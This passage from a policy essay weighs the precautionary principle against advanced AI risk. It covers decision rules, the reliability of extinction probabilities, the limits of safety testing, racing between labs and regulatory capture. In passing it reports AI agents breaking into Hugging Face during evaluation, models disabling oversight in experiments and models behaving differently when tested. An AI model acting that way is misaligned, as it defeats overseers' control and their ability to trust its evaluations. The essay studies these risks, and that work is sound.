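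If the second condition does hold, maximin may not add much, because the cases where Gardiner's version is most secure are also the least controversial. Sunstein notes that if avoiding a possible catastrophe costs a dollar, people should obviously pay it and need no special rule to see this.

The third condition holds for releasing a dangerous system, since extinction and permanent loss of control are unacceptable by almost any standard. However, the worst outcome of the option that maximin selects must itself be acceptable. A testing period probably meets this requirement, but a worldwide halt that governments enforce by threatening war might not.

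The fourth condition excludes far-fetched disasters. According to Jeroen Hopster, the philosopher Henry Shue calls it the "anti-paranoia requirement". AI probably meets this condition too, given the laboratory experiments on loss of control and the break-in at Hugging Face. There is much less evidence for the further steps to extinction, but a threat can be realistic without being proven.

Phillips-Robins objects that any such plausibility threshold reintroduces probabilities. If regulators can judge that a threat is likely enough to count, they might as well use that judgment in a cost-benefit analysis. This does not quite follow, because people can have good reason to think a risk is not negligible without being able to say whether it is 1% or 30%. But Gardiner's rule does depend on some judgment about likelihood.

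Gardiner's conditions therefore give good support to temporary precautions that sacrifice little, such as testing before release. They give much less support to a permanent ban, unless one accepts Aldred's reading.

### Repeated releases

A risk that looks small for one release can become large over many. If each release has an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 releases is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. Taleb and colleagues point out that if people repeatedly take even a one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin, the probability of ruin approaches certainty. They conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

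That conclusion fails if the risk shrinks fast enough. If the first release carried a 0.5% risk and each later release were half as risky as the one before, the total would stay below 1% however many releases there were. The risks might also not be independent. If the danger comes from a flaw in the way a company trains all its models, and the first release would have revealed it, the next 99 add little risk. But more capable models could be more dangerous, in which case 39% would be too low.

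The benefits of repeated releases add up along with the risks, so repetition alone does not count against expected value. With the payoffs in the example and a 0.05% risk, releasing without delay has the higher expected value every time, even though 100 such releases carry about a 5% chance of catastrophe. Someone who maximizes expected value accepts that 5% chance in return for getting 100 safe systems sooner. That trade is reasonable only if the −10,000 covers everything a catastrophe would destroy, including the benefits of all later systems.

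Repetition is a bigger problem for rules that apply only above some level of risk. Drawing on work by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Vredenburgh (2025) shows in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* that each decision to develop a slightly more advanced system may add too little risk to trigger the precautionary principle, while the whole series adds more than enough. For example, a regulator who disregards risks below 1% would approve 100 releases that each carry a 0.5% risk of catastrophe, although the combined risk is 39%. The principle does not specify whether regulators should judge each release or the whole series. Vredenburgh expects politicians to focus on the short term, as they have with climate change.

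### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The irreversibility of a harm is a further reason to wait. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) compares precaution to buying a financial option, which gives the buyer the right, but not the obligation, to do something later. Regulators who know little about an irreversible harm can pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later, when they know more.

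In the release example, suppose the chance of hazard is 0.5%. Releasing at once has an expected value of about 50. If the company waits, learns nothing and releases anyway, every outcome is 10 lower and the expected value is about 40. If it waits and the tests reveal which kind of system it has, the expected value is about 89. The benefit of waiting comes entirely from what the company learns. At this probability, finding out which kind of system it has is worth about half the value of a safe release.

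The argument for delay is strongest when nobody can reverse a release, as with an open-weight model. But delay can also do irreversible harm, since people may die of diseases that the system would have helped to cure.

Opponents of regulation can also appeal to the value of waiting. Until 2023, guidance for American regulators suggested that they consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, though it warned that delay has costs. Where a release is irreversible but legislators can repeal the rule against it, the option argument favours adopting the rule first and collecting the data afterwards. But *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) observes that politicians may be tempted to put off worthwhile precautions because the costs often come immediately and the benefits much later.

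### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Harsanyi criticised maximin for letting remote possibilities determine choices, but expected value can have the same effect if the harm is large enough. If the −10,000 in the example were minus one quadrillion, the company should delay whenever the chance of hazard was above one in 100 trillion. Anyone who could describe a sufficiently terrible disaster could then block almost anything. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. The best-known example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger with no weapon demands money and threatens an unimaginably large harm.

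Phillips-Robins discusses some scientists' suggestion that particle accelerators had a tiny chance of creating a "strangelet", a clump of quarks that could destroy the Earth. The legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion or more. At $600 trillion, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $600 million, and many estimates of the cost are far higher.

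The economist Martin Weitzman found a related problem in climate economics. When extreme outcomes are likely enough, standard assumptions can make the expected cost of climate change infinite, which implies that society should spend nearly all its income on preventing climate change. Economists can avoid this by capping the loss, for instance at the value they place on human survival, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap.

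Ignoring very small probabilities does not solve the problem either. A 99.999% chance of saving a million lives is better than saving one life for certain. A slightly smaller chance of saving many more lives seems better still, and repeating this step eventually leads to a gamble that could save an enormous number of lives but will almost certainly save no one. Someone who rejects that gamble because its chance of success is so small has to say which step was the mistake.

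Phillips-Robins argues that a claim that a policy will save billions of people is more likely to rest on an error than a claim that it will save ten. The probability assigned to an effect should therefore fall as the claimed effect grows, and in some models it falls so fast that the expected value falls too. This is a partial answer to the problem of tiny probabilities of enormous effects dominating a cost-benefit analysis. Phillips-Robins would still have officials start with such an analysis, but if the result depended on a probability of this kind, they would also have to explain in words why the policy made sense.

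How much this objection matters for AI depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. A 10% chance of extinction, the figure Hubinger gave, is not tiny in this sense, and taking precautions against it is more like buying insurance. The objection applies in full for someone who puts the chance at one in a billion. It can also apply to a particular measure when the overall risk is high, because a single reporting rule or safety test may have only a minute chance of preventing the catastrophe.

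## The argument that advanced AI calls for precaution

The precautionary principle and the decision rules tell people how to respond to a threat once they have judged it serious. Whether advanced AI is such a threat is a separate question. The argument that it is has four premises:

1. Advanced AI could cause extreme and irreversible harm.
2. That possibility is plausible enough to act on.
3. Present tests can reveal danger in a model but cannot rule it out.
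4. Waiting for proof may leave too little time to act.

Anyone who accepts all four should want governments to act before the proof arrives. The argument does not settle what they should do, and its supporters favour measures ranging from compulsory incident reports to a worldwide halt.

### The 2024 statement and what happened next

The fullest version of the argument is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. Bengio and 24 coauthors argued that being unprepared for powerful AI would be far worse than preparing too early.

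"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" predicted that AI would improve quickly. Spending on training the most advanced models was tripling every year, while chips became 1.4 times more cost-effective and training methods 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these rates imply a roughly tenfold annual increase in effective computing power. Yet only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. The paper treated it as a serious possibility that AI would outperform people in many critical areas by the end of the 2030s. Governments had taken decades to confront climate change, and the paper warned that for AI, "decades could be too long".

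To get around disagreement about when dangerous capabilities will arrive, they proposed rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches specified capabilities and relax if progress slows. People who expect no dangerous capabilities can accept such rules, because on their view the rules will never take effect. They also asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

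Their claim about speed has held up well. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice the earlier rate since October 2025. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), has since called for slower capability improvements so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

Preparation has changed much less. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which states that the world still lacks the tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole. Even people who oppose heavy restrictions complain about the lack of preparation. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that both camps support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety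 researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan had yet to see concrete US federal action on any of these.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Regulators usually learn from accidents. Investigators work out why an aircraft crashed, and airlines fix the same fault in other aircraft. This works only if people survive the accident and can still make changes. Nobody could learn from extinction, and people who had permanently lost control of AI systems could not apply what they had learned. Survivors of an engineered pandemic could prepare for the next one, but they could not recall the pathogen once it had been released.

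Few critics say such harm is impossible. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) dismisses extinction by 2030 as a fantasy but accepts that AI carries many real risks. Ball objects in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Some of the *Science* article's authors had industry ties. Jeff Clune, for example, advised Google DeepMind, and two others had co-founded AI companies. These ties are a reason to check the article's claims carefully, but they do not show that the claims are false.

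A more substantial objection is that AI may spread as slowly as electricity did, which would give society decades to notice its harms and correct them. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan developed the comparison. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric power until they reorganised their factories around it, which took 40 years.

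This argument applies better to unemployment than to extreme risks. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. A loss of control could also begin inside an AI company before anyone outside has used the system, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still under evaluation.

### Are the probabilities good enough?

The best-known objection to the argument concerns the likelihood of disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar events, but extinction by AI has no close precedent. The second is to deduce the probability from a reliable model. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how their frequency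 falls with size, but nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics. The only remaining way is to rely on the forecaster's own judgment.

These judgments vary widely. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterward, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to see on the published graph.

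Track records cannot show who is right about rare events either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet if the two forecast different events, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show under a standard scoring rule that the first is better. If they forecast the same events, their scores would differ only on the rare ones, so something like 100,000 forecasts would be enough, but nobody makes that many.

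Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are also too high. People who believe AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and some scoring rules penalize underestimating a rare risk far more than exaggerating it. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic state cannot legitimately limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants to restrict AI development must justify the estimates. In the meantime, they want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

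Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the numbers, but the uncertainty applies in both directions, as it did with Hubinger's 10%. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and no record of similar cases supports that forecast either. The argument about legitimacy has a similar problem, because people who would bear the risk can reasonably reject a policy that assumes it is negligible.

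In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) offers a way to discuss plausibility without relying on a single probability. Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Your "belief" that a star will come up is the strength of the evidence for it, which is 1/6 because only one side definitely has a star. The "plausibility" of a star is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. Two sides are definitely blank, so the plausibility is 4/6. If you guess the probability from the sides you have seen, you get 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 represents your ignorance about the three sides you haven't seen.

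In one study, a group of forecasters worried about AI put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25%, 250 times the sceptics' figure. Lohn shows that very different evidence could lie behind the 25%. The forecasters might have strong evidence on both sides, with 25% of the total weight for extinction and 75% against. Or they might know almost nothing, with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and the rest ignorance. The ratio of for to against is the same in both cases, but the plausibility of extinction is 25% in the first and 99.7% in the second.

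So a danger can be plausible even when nobody can give a good probability for it. But this standard is too easy to meet. A danger that nobody has studied is close to 100% plausible in this sense, and so is any unexamined danger of the precaution itself, so Manson's objection to the "catastrophe principle" applies again. The positive evidence is a better guide. For AI, it includes the virology results, the experiments in which models disabled oversight, and the Hugging Face break-in. This evidence supports the early steps towards disaster much better than the later ones, so, like Gardiner's conditions, it justifies light precautions more easily than burdensome ones.

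### Narayanan and Kapoor's current position

Kapoor and Narayanan have since made their position more explicitly conditional. In their May 2026 essay, they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted but say it needs a stronger justification than a response to demonstrated harm does. They require an even stronger justification when a measure restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild measure.

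Their preferred alternative is resilience, society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. For instance, governments could help hospitals and power grids find their security flaws, or improve the screening of synthetic biology orders. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI, but they are less reassuring about loss of control. Bengio and colleagues expected that sufficiently capable AI systems would eventually get around human-made defences.

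In his July keynote, Narayanan says the comparison with earlier technologies holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to announce a new research organisation that will, among other things, look for early warnings of such a discontinuity. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked results and open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the AI agents' papers.

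This is consistent with METR's guess that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. AI can speed up research considerably by doing the parts that are easy to check, even if it cannot yet do a whole project well. It is still unclear how much warning people would get before AI could do the rest.

### What a clean test result shows

Thousands of safe answers in testing do not prove that a model can't give a dangerous one. Suppose testers try 3,000 times to make a model do something harmful, and it never does. If the model fails with probability p on each attempt, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^3000, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At that rate, 10 million uses would produce about 10,000 failures.

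More generally, if there are no failures in n tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 10 million would take about 30 million tests without a failure. The true rate may be zero, and most failures would do little damage. But when the risks are extreme, a few failures could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before the 1986 disaster. Taken alone, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

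The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the 3,000 prompts are 30 requests, each worded in 100 ways, and the model responds the same way to every wording, the testers have effectively run 30 tests. The limit then rises to about 10%. Attackers can also keep trying until something works. A model that fails once in 10,000 attempts has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, but someone who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

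Some models also recognise tests and may behave differently during them. Bengio and colleagues add that a model may show a dangerous ability in a slightly different setting, or after someone improves it. They conclude that any decision that depends on a model lacking such abilities needs a large safety margin.

Overall scores can also hide how reliable an agent is. According to Narayanan's keynote, an agent that scores 70% might complete the same 70% of tasks every time, or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task. None of the agent benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined distinguishes between these cases. Over about two years, the accuracy of leading models rose dramatically, but their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

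Tests can rule out danger in some cases. If a model cannot do basic laboratory planning even with expert help, testers can reasonably conclude that it won't design a weapon. It is harder to rule out danger from models that are close to a dangerous ability or already have it.

Tests can also exaggerate danger. Lohn mentions an analysis in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. That figure is precise, but it gives little idea of how a real crisis would develop or whether leaders would follow the advice.

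### Does precaution suit language models?

Language models are hard to test partly because people can use them for almost anything. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that precautionary frameworks therefore suit them badly. One such framework is the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI applications by risk and sets stricter requirements for riskier ones. The paper argues that regulators developed these frameworks for older "big data" systems and that language models are a different kind of technology. It recommends separate rules for specific applications instead of one general law.

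*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) supports part of this diagnosis, finding that generative AI is a poor regulatory target because it is general and adaptable, and that effective evaluations are difficult to design. A bank can check a system built only to predict loan defaults by comparing its predictions with what borrowers do. A language model is harder to evaluate because people can use it for many tasks, from drafting letters to writing malware.

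But AEI's remedy would do little about extreme risks. Rules for AI in medicine or banking would not cover a novice who asks a general chatbot for help with a pathogen, or an agent that escapes during testing, when it has no application yet. If regulators cannot list a model's uses in advance, they have good reason not to rely on sorting AI by use, and a reason to regulate the model itself or the company that builds it. Regulating either one can be just as precautionary.

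### The demand for evidence first

If tests cannot settle the matter in advance, governments could wait for evidence from experience. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the risks of very large AI models, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Some members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, noted that many people calling for "evidence-based policy" at the time were sceptical of catastrophic risk and critical of the bill.

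*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, made a more careful version of this demand. It called for more research on AI risks, more transparency and better monitoring of harms after release. It also said that "highly committal policy" should have to meet a high standard of evidence.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is skewed because technology companies choose what to disclose and fund or carry out much of the research on AI. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. An unprecedented danger also leaves no evidence of harm until the harm occurs.

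They add that industries have often used demands for proof to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer made a similar argument against drastic action on climate change. Casper and colleagues also criticise *A Path* for failing to disclose that five of its authors, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had ties to for-profit companies. A note later added to the article states that several authors had unlisted affiliations but does not name the companies.

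Those ties deserved disclosure, but they do not refute the argument any more than Clune's work for Google DeepMind refutes the case for precaution. The historical examples are also selective, because the warnings about tobacco and climate change turned out to be right. Kapoor and Narayanan give a counterexample in which the American government restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, and even began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. However, the government could reverse its mistake on encryption, but not the deaths from smoking that occurred while it waited for proof.

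The two sides have since moved closer together. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue that policy must help generate evidence as well as follow it. They say policymakers can look for ways to get evidence faster when experts disagree about a risk. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* adds that governments can help scientists work towards a consensus, including on what remains uncertain.

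### Policies that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone a process rule, because the rule can provide the missing information.

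They list 15 such policies. If developers had to register frontier models, governments would know which ones existed, including those that companies used only internally. Independent assessors could check a company's own tests. Incident reports and monitoring after release would reveal failures in real use that 3,000 laboratory tests can easily miss, but by then people would already be exposed to the model.

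Several of the policies require companies to document risks and safety measures. Companies now have a reason not to, because a written warning from an engineer can help the other side in a lawsuit. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that cautions companies about this. If the law required the records and courts could compare them with other developers' records, companies would no longer be safer leaving risks undocumented.

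By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 policies by February 2025. Britain and Canada had each adopted only one, a national institute to study AI. The United States had an institute too, but Donald Trump had just revoked the executive order behind a proposed rule on reporting models and computing power.

One objection is that these requirements would burden developers. Casper and colleagues answer that leading companies had already promised to meet the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments. Governments can also limit the requirements to systems above a certain cost or amount of computing power. These are crude measures of risk, but a company wrongly included in a registration scheme only has to do extra paperwork. Another objection is that the information might lead to stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues reply that if it does, it will be because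 legislators found the evidence persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

A bigger limitation is that evidence helps only if it arrives early enough. A rise in reported break-ins by AI agents could persuade a legislature to act, but reports would not help if the first serious incident were the catastrophe itself. *Radical Optionality*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that governments need years to build the capacity to govern transformative AI, so they cannot wait to start until its capabilities appear.

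Even an early start might not be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly society adapts to new technology, there is much more time. A reporting law that took two years to pass and one more to take effect would start producing data at the end of 2029, about two years after the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher and two decades before the median expert expects AI to outperform most professionals.

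## What precaution costs, and who else may go ahead

The four premises give governments a reason to act, but they don't account for the drawbacks of acting. People may wait longer for medicines and other benefits of AI. Careful developers or countries may fall behind less careful ones. Rules strict enough to be effective may also give more power to officials and to the companies already in the lead. Anyone who accepts the premises still has to show that acting is worth these drawbacks.

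### What delay costs

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to quantify the harm of delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He starts from the 170,000 people who die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. Superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths, so he rejects the comparison of AI with Russian roulette and compares it instead with risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

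In the simplest version of the calculation, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live roughly another 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, expected remaining life is 1,400(1 − x) years, which is more than 40 if x is below about 97%.

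That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, while most precautionary proposals are for a delay. In Bostrom's second model, launch can be delayed while safety research reduces the risk, but people go on dying in the meantime. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow. If the starting risk is low, it is usually best to launch at once.

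This model assumes a constant death rate, so an average of 40 years left to live implies that 2.5% of people die each year. If the starting risk is 10%, waiting a year is then worthwhile only if it brings the risk below about 7.8%. But the actual 62 million deaths a year are only about 0.75% of the world's population, because so many people are young. At that rate, lowering the risk to about 9.4% would be enough. The case for a short delay is therefore better than the model suggests.

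The model also counts only the years of life of people alive now. By the same formula, a plan certain to kill 97% of humanity would be acceptable if the survivors each lived 1,400 years. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom deliberately left out future generations. In 2003 he acknowledged that even very long delays could be worthwhile for their sake if the delays made extinction less likely.

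Economic growth is a weaker reason to hurry than medicine. Bostrom summarises a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The planner's decision depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. The planner accepts much more risk if the AI also lowers death rates.

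In practice, a day's delay would lead to far fewer than 170,000 deaths, because even a superintelligent system would need time to develop treatments and hospitals would need time to adopt them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption is the slow part, delaying the next model by a few months may do little harm. Medical researchers could also keep using existing models.

Delay could also leave defenders with weaker tools. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against other AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously. This is a good argument against stopping development, but a weaker one against delaying public release, because developers can use unreleased models to find weaknesses and warn defenders. For example, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new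 way to attack encryption standards intended for the coming decades. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but that it worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group.

### When a rival goes ahead

In the release-or-delay example, the company should delay if the chance that its system is hazardous is above about 0.1%, assuming nobody else releases the system in the meantime. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that a rival releases the same hazardous system while the company waits. Delay then prevents an expected harm of 4,990 instead of 9,980 if the system is hazardous, but still loses 10 if it is safe. The break-even chance of hazard therefore doubles to 0.2%.

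| Chance that a rival releases the hazardous system | Break-even chance of hazard |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 100% | None: delay gains nothing |

The argument that someone else will build the system anyway holds only if the rival is nearly certain to go ahead. A company that puts the chance of hazard at 1% should still delay alone unless it thinks the rival is at least 90% likely to go ahead.

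The company's interests may conflict with society's. If the rival would release a safe system just as early, society loses less from the company's delay, and society's break-even point stays at about 0.1% even with a 50% chance of a rival release. But the company loses customers by delaying. If that raised its loss from 10 to 50, its break-even point would be about 1%. If the chance of hazard were between those two figures, society would benefit from a delay that the company had reason to avoid.

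The best argument against slowing down alone is that falling behind might also make the world less safe. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he says authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. In the example, if the careful developer lost its lead and this raised the chance of a later catastrophe of the same size by just 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss would be 10, the same as from delaying a safe system. Nobody can measure such a small change in risk, so people who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about whether a careful developer should slow down.

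Amodei also thinks a leading company can pull others towards safer practices. Amodei says that recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular practice tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in it. This is the company's own account, and Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. There is also some evidence of pressure towards weaker safeguards. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that Anthropic has kept the option of lowering required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them.

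A company with a clear lead can give up some of it to be more careful. Anthropic recently delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. In September 2026 David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, told the leading labs to go ahead and slow down, since they were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. *Mike Johnson Told the AI Companies to Regulate Themselves* (Saunders, 2026) reports that the Republican Speaker of the House took a similar position, opposing a moratorium, warning about China and calling safety the companies' responsibility.

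This advice works less well when several rivals are close behind. If five rivals each have an independent 20% chance of going ahead, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. An agreement that all of them kept would bring the break-even point back to 0.1%. However, competitors who agree to hold back products may be breaking antitrust law, and the labs had asked Congress for a bill to address this. A law that applied to everyone in a country would avoid the problem there. The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement by the beginning of December.

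Even people who want to cooperate may fail to. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could pay to prevent a climate catastrophe. When players did not know where the threshold for catastrophe lay, cooperation collapsed because each expected too little from the others. AI developers are in much the same position as those players.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Countries have no shared legislature to bind them. The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but the written results are short. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed an AI agreement as its seventh item. The two governments would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November.

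The American text, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly the same, except that it refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and puts the next exchange "by" November. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it, or what each side would tell the other.

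Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) does not mention any session of the dialogue due that month. The two presidents were to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

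These agreements could help prevent an accidental war, or let one government warn the other about an AI system that has escaped. They do not limit what either country may develop or release, so they barely change the chance that a rival will go ahead. An agreement that set limits would also need a way to check that both sides kept to them.

The two countries are still competing. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls. The controls could allow more time for caution by holding China back, but they may also make cooperation harder. Asia Times describes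 a consensus in China that more controls would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

### Who gains from the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them to its own advantage. Sacks alleged this when Amodei published an outline of AI legislation in November 2026 that included audits, compulsory risk assessments and limits on the pace of development. Sacks called these "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and startups cannot. If complying cost $20 million per model, for example, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a startup with $20 million would spend everything it had. A business with dozens of small custom models would have to pay for each one.

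The obvious reply is to exempt small developers. Sacks had already accepted part of this in October, when he wrote that some ideas in a draft bill attributed to Anthropic could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies". The disagreement is therefore narrower than the charge of capture suggests. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft applied to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and Sacks warned that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

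A fixed compute threshold does reach smaller companies over time, because the cost of 10²⁵ operations halves about every two years at the rate of chip improvement given in the 2024 *Science* article. But training methods are improving too, so models below the threshold also become more capable, and raising it to spare startups would exempt increasingly capable models. Safety advocates already worry about small open-weight models. Basing the rule on tests of what a model can do would avoid some of this difficulty, but someone would have to pay for the tests.

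Sacks was suspicious of Anthropic before the current plan. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported the same accusation in October 2025, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "perplexing". Sacks's side has interests of its own, though neither side's motives determine what the rules would do. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group critical of Sacks, counts 12 industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments among the 13 members of the council that Sacks co-chairs.

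Some of Amodei's proposals would not protect incumbents. Audits may keep newcomers out, but a compulsory wait before a new model can help build the next one would hold back the leader most and give others time to catch up. Fortune replied to Sacks in August 2026 that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but an industry can thrive with very few companies. Two manufacturers make most of the world's large airliners, though this is probably due more to the cost of designing an airliner than to safety rules.

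People who want strict regulation also worry about regulatory capture. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to provide the solution. Legislators could meet this objection by taking advice from people with no stake in the companies.

Precaution can also concentrate power, which is a more serious drawback than lost competition. A government that can block the training of a model could use that power to punish a critic or help an ally. A company that withholds a model from the public but keeps using it has abilities that nobody else has. VandeHei and Allen relay a report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. If so, rules that apply only at release would reduce misuse by the public but leave the strongest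 systems with the companies that built them. Leaving AI unregulated does not prevent this either, since a company can still choose to keep a model to itself.

### Resilience as an alternative

Resilience, the alternative that Kapoor and Narayanan prefer, avoids many of these drawbacks. Screening DNA orders, for example, does not delay a cure or require a licence to build AI, and it works whatever a rival does. Suppose such measures halved the harm from a hazardous release in the example, from 10,000 to 5,000 units. If the system had a 1% chance of being hazardous and a rival were certain to release it, delay would achieve nothing, but the measures would still reduce expected harm by 50 units.

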